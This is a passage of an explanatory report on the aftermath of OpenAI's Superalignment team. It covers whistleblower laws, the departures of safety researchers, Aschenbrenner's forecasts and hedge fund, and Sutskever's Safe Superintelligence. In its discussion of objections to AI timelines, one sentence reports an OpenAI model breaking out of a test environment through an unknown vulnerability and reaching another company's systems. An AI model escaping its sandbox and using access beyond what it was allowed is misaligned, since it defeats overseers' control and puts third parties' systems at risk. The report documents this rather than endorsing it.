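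The law gives people in his position limited help. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger federal rules, point out that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if they concern "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards.

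The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closer to what the letter's signers wanted. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer who reported the security holes that Saunders described would have a fair case under Grassley's wording, since a foreign government might want to steal the model. Under SB 53, the same engineer might have to argue that the theft could plausibly lead to dozens of deaths.

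Grassley's bill addresses the signers' main complaint almost exactly, and Sayidali and colleagues cite both the letter and Kokotajlo's refusal in arguing for it. But they wrote as advocates two years after the letter, so their article is not evidence of why Grassley drafted the bill as he did. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late August, the protections were still a proposal.

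Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it might also override SB 53's protections. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill that September, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. It is unclear how much of the framework Saunders endorsed remains in that bill.

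### Why did so many people leave?

Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI by August. He was counting from outside, but his estimate looks about right. It implies fourteen departures. Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left in the six months to May 2024, and Goldman named eight more in August, for a total of fifteen. The lists may not cover quite the same people as his estimate, and OpenAI had fired two of the fifteen, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.

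The reasons are much less certain. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", and he suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He told Goldman he could not speak to the reasoning behind all the resignations. There is also no comparison figure for how many people left OpenAI's other research teams over the same months.

A few of them gave their reasons publicly. Leike wrote that he had reached a breaking point with the leadership. Saunders told the Senate that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. Lawfare quotes Kokotajlo as saying that he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". It connects this with the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the directors had also said they could not trust him to share safety-relevant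 information candidly. Loss of trust is the best supported explanation for these three departures. It would be a mistake to extend it to everyone on the lists, because people who leave in protest are more likely to explain themselves in public than people who leave for a better offer.

OpenAI said it had reorganised. That is plausible, since Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across their companies, and all three argued that the work benefits from being close to the products. Critics replied that safety work without its own team loses its claim on resources and its influence over decisions. Later events at OpenAI favour the critics. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's safety responsibilities without a dedicated team, and he too had left by August. Some alignment research did continue, as the previous section described. A reorganisation explains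 the team's dissolution better than it explains its leaders' resignations.

Some of the departures were probably just sought-after people changing jobs. AI companies were competing hard for researchers, and Leike was at Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. But an ordinary job change is a poor explanation for the departure of Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose nearly $2 million so that he could speak. It also doesn't explain why people who wanted to do alignment research thought they could do it better elsewhere.

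Other outsiders thought the departures mattered little because the danger was far off. Goldman reported that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, believed AGI was decades away and that fear of it would lead to laws that stifle innovation. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Leike that people needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI smarter than humans. He compared the urgency to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that fly at nearly the speed of sound.

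This argument concerns whether the team's work was urgent, and it could be correct even if everyone who left did so because they distrusted Altman. Later events have weakened it. By 2026, AI agents were doing alignment research at Anthropic, and Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability and reached another company's systems.

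Court filings have added some evidence, mostly about trust. Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked to file a brief in the case in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, is on Goldman's list of departed safety researchers and had since joined Anthropic. In a declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices, according to Fortune. The brief was about the company's nonprofit structure, so it offers little evidence about the Superalignment team.

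Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified at the trial in spring 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said that OpenAI had offered members of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams other jobs in the company, which fits OpenAI's account of a reorganisation. The report of her testimony says the Superalignment team ended in late 2024, but this is almost certainly wrong, given the announcements in May of that year.

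None of this testimony led to a finding about safety. The judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). On 18 May the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026).

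## What did Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ilya Sutskever build after OpenAI?

Aschenbrenner and Sutskever left OpenAI about five weeks apart, and each came to control billions of dollars because investors shared his view of superintelligence, though the two men's views conflict. Aschenbrenner expects that more computing power and better algorithms will produce superintelligence by 2028, and he runs a hedge fund that invests based on that forecast. Sutskever thinks the field still lacks a basic idea about how machines should learn, and his company is looking for it in private.

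### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a model that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with his estimate that the computing power behind the leading models had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, added another half an order of magnitude. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

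If effective compute grew tenfold each year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best models at the end of 2027 would have more than 50,000 times as much as GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's own range was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, with a best guess of about 100,000. He estimated that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was roughly that big, and that it took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another such jump might take them to the level of an expert.

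He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model does worse when it has to answer at once than when it can work for days with tools. These gains are harder to quantify, but the forecast depends on them. It also depends on the comparison with schoolchildren being right, because the calculation covers only how much effective compute a model will have, not what the model can do with it.

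Aschenbrenner then argued that companies would run millions of copies of a model that could do AI research, and that these might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. At half an order of magnitude per year, ten years of progress is five orders of magnitude, so that single year would bring another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and superintelligence would follow AGI quickly.

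The essay's case for government involvement depends on superintelligence arriving this quickly. If it does, a lead of a year or two could decide a war, and Aschenbrenner thought the labs' security was far too weak to stop China from stealing their work. He wanted the US government to help secure the labs immediately. He expected the government to be running the AGI project itself by 2027 or 2028, with the companies working under it.

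### How the forecasts have fared

On 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his fund's investors a 167-page letter estimating that effective compute had grown about tenfold a year in recent years, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about threefold, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). These figures almost exactly match what he predicted in his essay, but he has bet on this trend as an investor, so his estimate may be biased.

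*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, who wrote that several of the essay's predictions had come true. Aschenbrenner had predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that software firms would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks.

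Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about one gigawatt of electricity in 2026 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than a fifth of US generation. He was right that power would become a bottleneck. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026) lists grid connections among the limits on how fast computing can grow. But that bottleneck also makes his 2030 figure harder to reach.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was close but too high. He expected a big technology company to be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. Anthropic had reached $81 billion by October, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. He now forecasts more than $1 trillion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by the end of 2027. According to 凤凰网, that would take roughly sevenfold growth, which implies the two companies were already earning a combined total of around $140 billion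 a year.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about politics and competition have been less accurate. He expected open models to fall behind as the leading labs stopped publishing their methods, but open models from China have stayed within months of the leaders. The US government has become much more involved, as he predicted. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. But private companies still build and own the models, and there is no sign yet of a government AGI project.

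The deadline for the forecast of AGI by 2027 is a year away. In the November letter, Aschenbrenner predicted that Claude would automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He also predicted superhuman AI researchers around the end of that year and full superintelligence in 2028. He conceded that he had assumed the curve behind the Claude figures rather than fitting it to data.

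There is better evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Aschenbrenner concluded that algorithms were improving at two to three times their old pace. That is a large effect, but the intelligence explosion described in the essay would require about ten times the old pace.

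### Objections to the essay

*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, objects that trends stop, citing the maxim "what can't go on forever, won't", but adds that an unlikely danger may still deserve attention. Aschenbrenner had largely accepted the objection. He named the shortage of new training text as a major uncertainty, and he argued that spending could not keep growing, nor chip design keep improving, at this rate much beyond 2030. He therefore thought AGI would probably come this decade or else might take far longer.

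The quality of the data is a more serious problem. 虎嗅网 notes that much of the evidence that AI speeds up research comes from the companies' own reports. Aschenbrenner extends this evidence along straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where a small error in the slope becomes a very large error within two or three years.

Critics also worry that telling Washington it is in a race with China helps to start one. Aschenbrenner argued in the essay that the race would come anyway, and that the US would need a comfortable lead to be able to slow down for safety when it mattered. Once clearly ahead, he wrote, the US could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. This plan works only if the lead is large and everyone in charge is willing to give some of it up, and with Chinese models only months behind, the lead would be small.

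Like the Superalignment team, Aschenbrenner planned to hand most alignment research over to AI. He was optimistic that this would work, but wrote that things could easily go wrong during an intelligence explosion, when researchers might have only months to align systems far beyond any they had studied. He proposed devoting a large share of computing power to alignment during that period and relying on several layers of monitoring and security in case alignment failed. This plan again depends on having time to spare, so his optimism about alignment is justified only if his optimism about the lead is.

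Even sceptics agreed that the essay mattered. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine a national security official reading it and deciding it required action. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the essay was a big achievement, though its ideas were not new.

### The hedge fund

Aschenbrenner was already planning an investment firm when he discussed the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast the day it was released. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, Aschenbrenner's backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Gross also co-founded Sutskever's company in June 2024.

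The fund, Situational Awareness LP, started in November 2024 with just over $100 million (Faisal, *AI Is Now Building Itself*, 2026). It bought shares in chipmakers and data centre companies and bet against software firms that AI might replace. It managed about $1.5 billion by October 2025 and more than $4 billion by the start of 2026, then gained 439% in the first half of that year.

Reports differ on how large Aschenbrenner's hedge fund became. The Financial Times put it at more than $20 billion before the summer, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gave a peak of $45 billion in July. The fund lost 67% that month and ended it with about $10 billion, so it would have started July with about $30 billion unless investors moved a lot of money in or out.

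Borrowing nearly destroyed the fund. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. If a fund holds even three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own money, a 30% fall in the shares wipes out 90% of that money. Some of the fund's main holdings fell about 30% in July. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell.

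On 30 July, Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the publicly traded portfolio at more than 10% below market value. Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders and kept a large stake in Anthropic. He wrote to investors that he took "full responsibility for these events."

Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year to September. These figures are consistent if the fund had gained 439% by the end of June, turning $1 into $5.39, before the 65% loss reduced that to $1.89. But anyone who invested in June had lost about two thirds of their money by the end of September.

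The fund's public filings can give a misleading picture of its size. Large US investment managers have to list their US-traded shares and options every quarter. An option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, usually costs a small fraction of the share price, but the filing counts it at the full value of the underlying shares. A fund that pays $5 million for options on $100 million of shares therefore reports $100 million. Options that pay off when a share falls add to the total in the same way. Fortune (2026) noted that the filings leave out short positions and foreign investments. They also leave out stakes in private companies. At the end of September 2026, the fund reported $1.58 billion in its filing but managed about $10 billion, mostly in private investments.

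That filing is also the best guide to how the fund did when AI stocks fell in the autumn. The fund's largest listed shareholding was a stake worth more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and a further 11% in November, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it kept the whole stake. If it did, it lost roughly $275 million, or less than 3% of its assets. The fund had stopped borrowing, so a fall like this could not force it to sell.

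The fund now depends much more on Anthropic. Its stake in the company was worth about $5 billion in November, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. The Financial Times reported that Aschenbrenner had discussed borrowing again and raising outside money in 2027 but had not decided on either.

The charge of a conflict of interest is strongest here, because Aschenbrenner tells investors that Anthropic will grow enormously and profits if they believe him. Several former OpenAI colleagues regarded him as a lucky novice "repackaging hype into a hedge fund pitch", in the words of a profile quoted by Fortune (2025).

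Aschenbrenner launched the essay and the plan for the firm together, which weakens the defense that he held these views before he had a fund. His defenders can argue more strongly that a forecaster who will lose money by being wrong has a good reason to be careful. But that applies to his private beliefs more than to his public statements, because prices can rise when people believe a forecast, whether or not it later comes true, and an investor can sell in the meantime. The fund's results are also a poor test of the forecast. In July, borrowing nearly ruined Aschenbrenner, even though many of his predictions about AI were coming true that year. Elon Musk made a similar point about the November letter, agreeing with its view of superintelligence but stressing how much the timing of an investment matters.

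### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company's only goal was to build a safe superintelligence, and it planned to sell nothing before then. The founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They said that without product launches, SSI could "scale in peace". As long as investors were willing to wait, its researchers would not have to compete with the "shiny products" that Jan Leike had complained about at OpenAI.

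Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), raised $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). Reuters put its valuation at $5 billion. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, with no revenue and no product, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The valuation at which it raised the remaining $4 billion or so is unclear.

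Gross left SSI on 29 June 2025 for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever became chief executive, with Levy as president, and told staff and investors that SSI was flattered by the interest but meant to finish its work. He wrote that it had the computing power and people it needed. In July 2026, SSI gained access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new AI computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

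### What Sutskever thinks is missing

The best public account of SSI's thinking is an interview Sutskever gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and computing power. He thought more scaling would still help but doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform what AI can do. He said the field was returning to research.

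Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorising every technique, and a person to one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. The second would probably have the better career. Poor generalisation would explain why models do so well on tests but make strange mistakes at work, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. He said he had ideas about what was missing but would not discuss them publicly.

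Sutskever estimated that it would take 5 to 20 years to build an AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. The low end of that range is 2030, two years later than Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence. The rapid progress of 2026 is some evidence against Sutskever's view, because AI began to speed up research without any announced breakthrough in generalisation. But it does not refute his view, since a model could write most of a lab's code and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new job.

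On alignment, Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier than making one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient and might understand others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself, as people seem to do. Patel objected that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs, which would make people a tiny minority of those the system cared about. Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best goal, and said that limiting the power of the strongest systems would help. He did not explain how to make a model care in this way or how to check that it did.

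He had also become less sure that SSI should release nothing before superintelligence. He said that was still the default plan, but SSI might change it if superintelligence took too long, and he now saw more value in letting the world see powerful AI and adapt to it gradually. Even under the original plan, he added, SSI would release the final system in stages.

### Has SSI released anything?

SSI had published no research by late August 2026, according to 机器之心, and has apparently released none since. Sutskever has spent more than two years and an unknown share of $7 billion on work that nobody outside the company can assess.

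In early August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name the developer, but people guessed SSI because his firm has invested in it. Another commentator passed on an unverified rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. None of this establishes that SSI has a finished model or that any model it has is safe.

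Critics object that nobody can judge the safety of secret work. SSI can reply that a model it never releases can't help a member of the public build a weapon, and that publishing its ideas would hand them to less careful companies. Both are fair reasons to keep capabilities secret. But an unreleased model still poses risks, and neither reason explains why SSI has published nothing about how it tests its models, when it would stop training, or how it guards against theft.

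Sutskever set a higher standard for the Superalignment team, whose solution was supposed to convince other researchers. SSI cannot meet that standard without showing its work to someone outside the company. It wouldn't have to publish everything; it could, for instance, let independent evaluators examine its work under a confidentiality agreement. The law puts little pressure on SSI to do this. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, but only if they earn more than $500 million a year.
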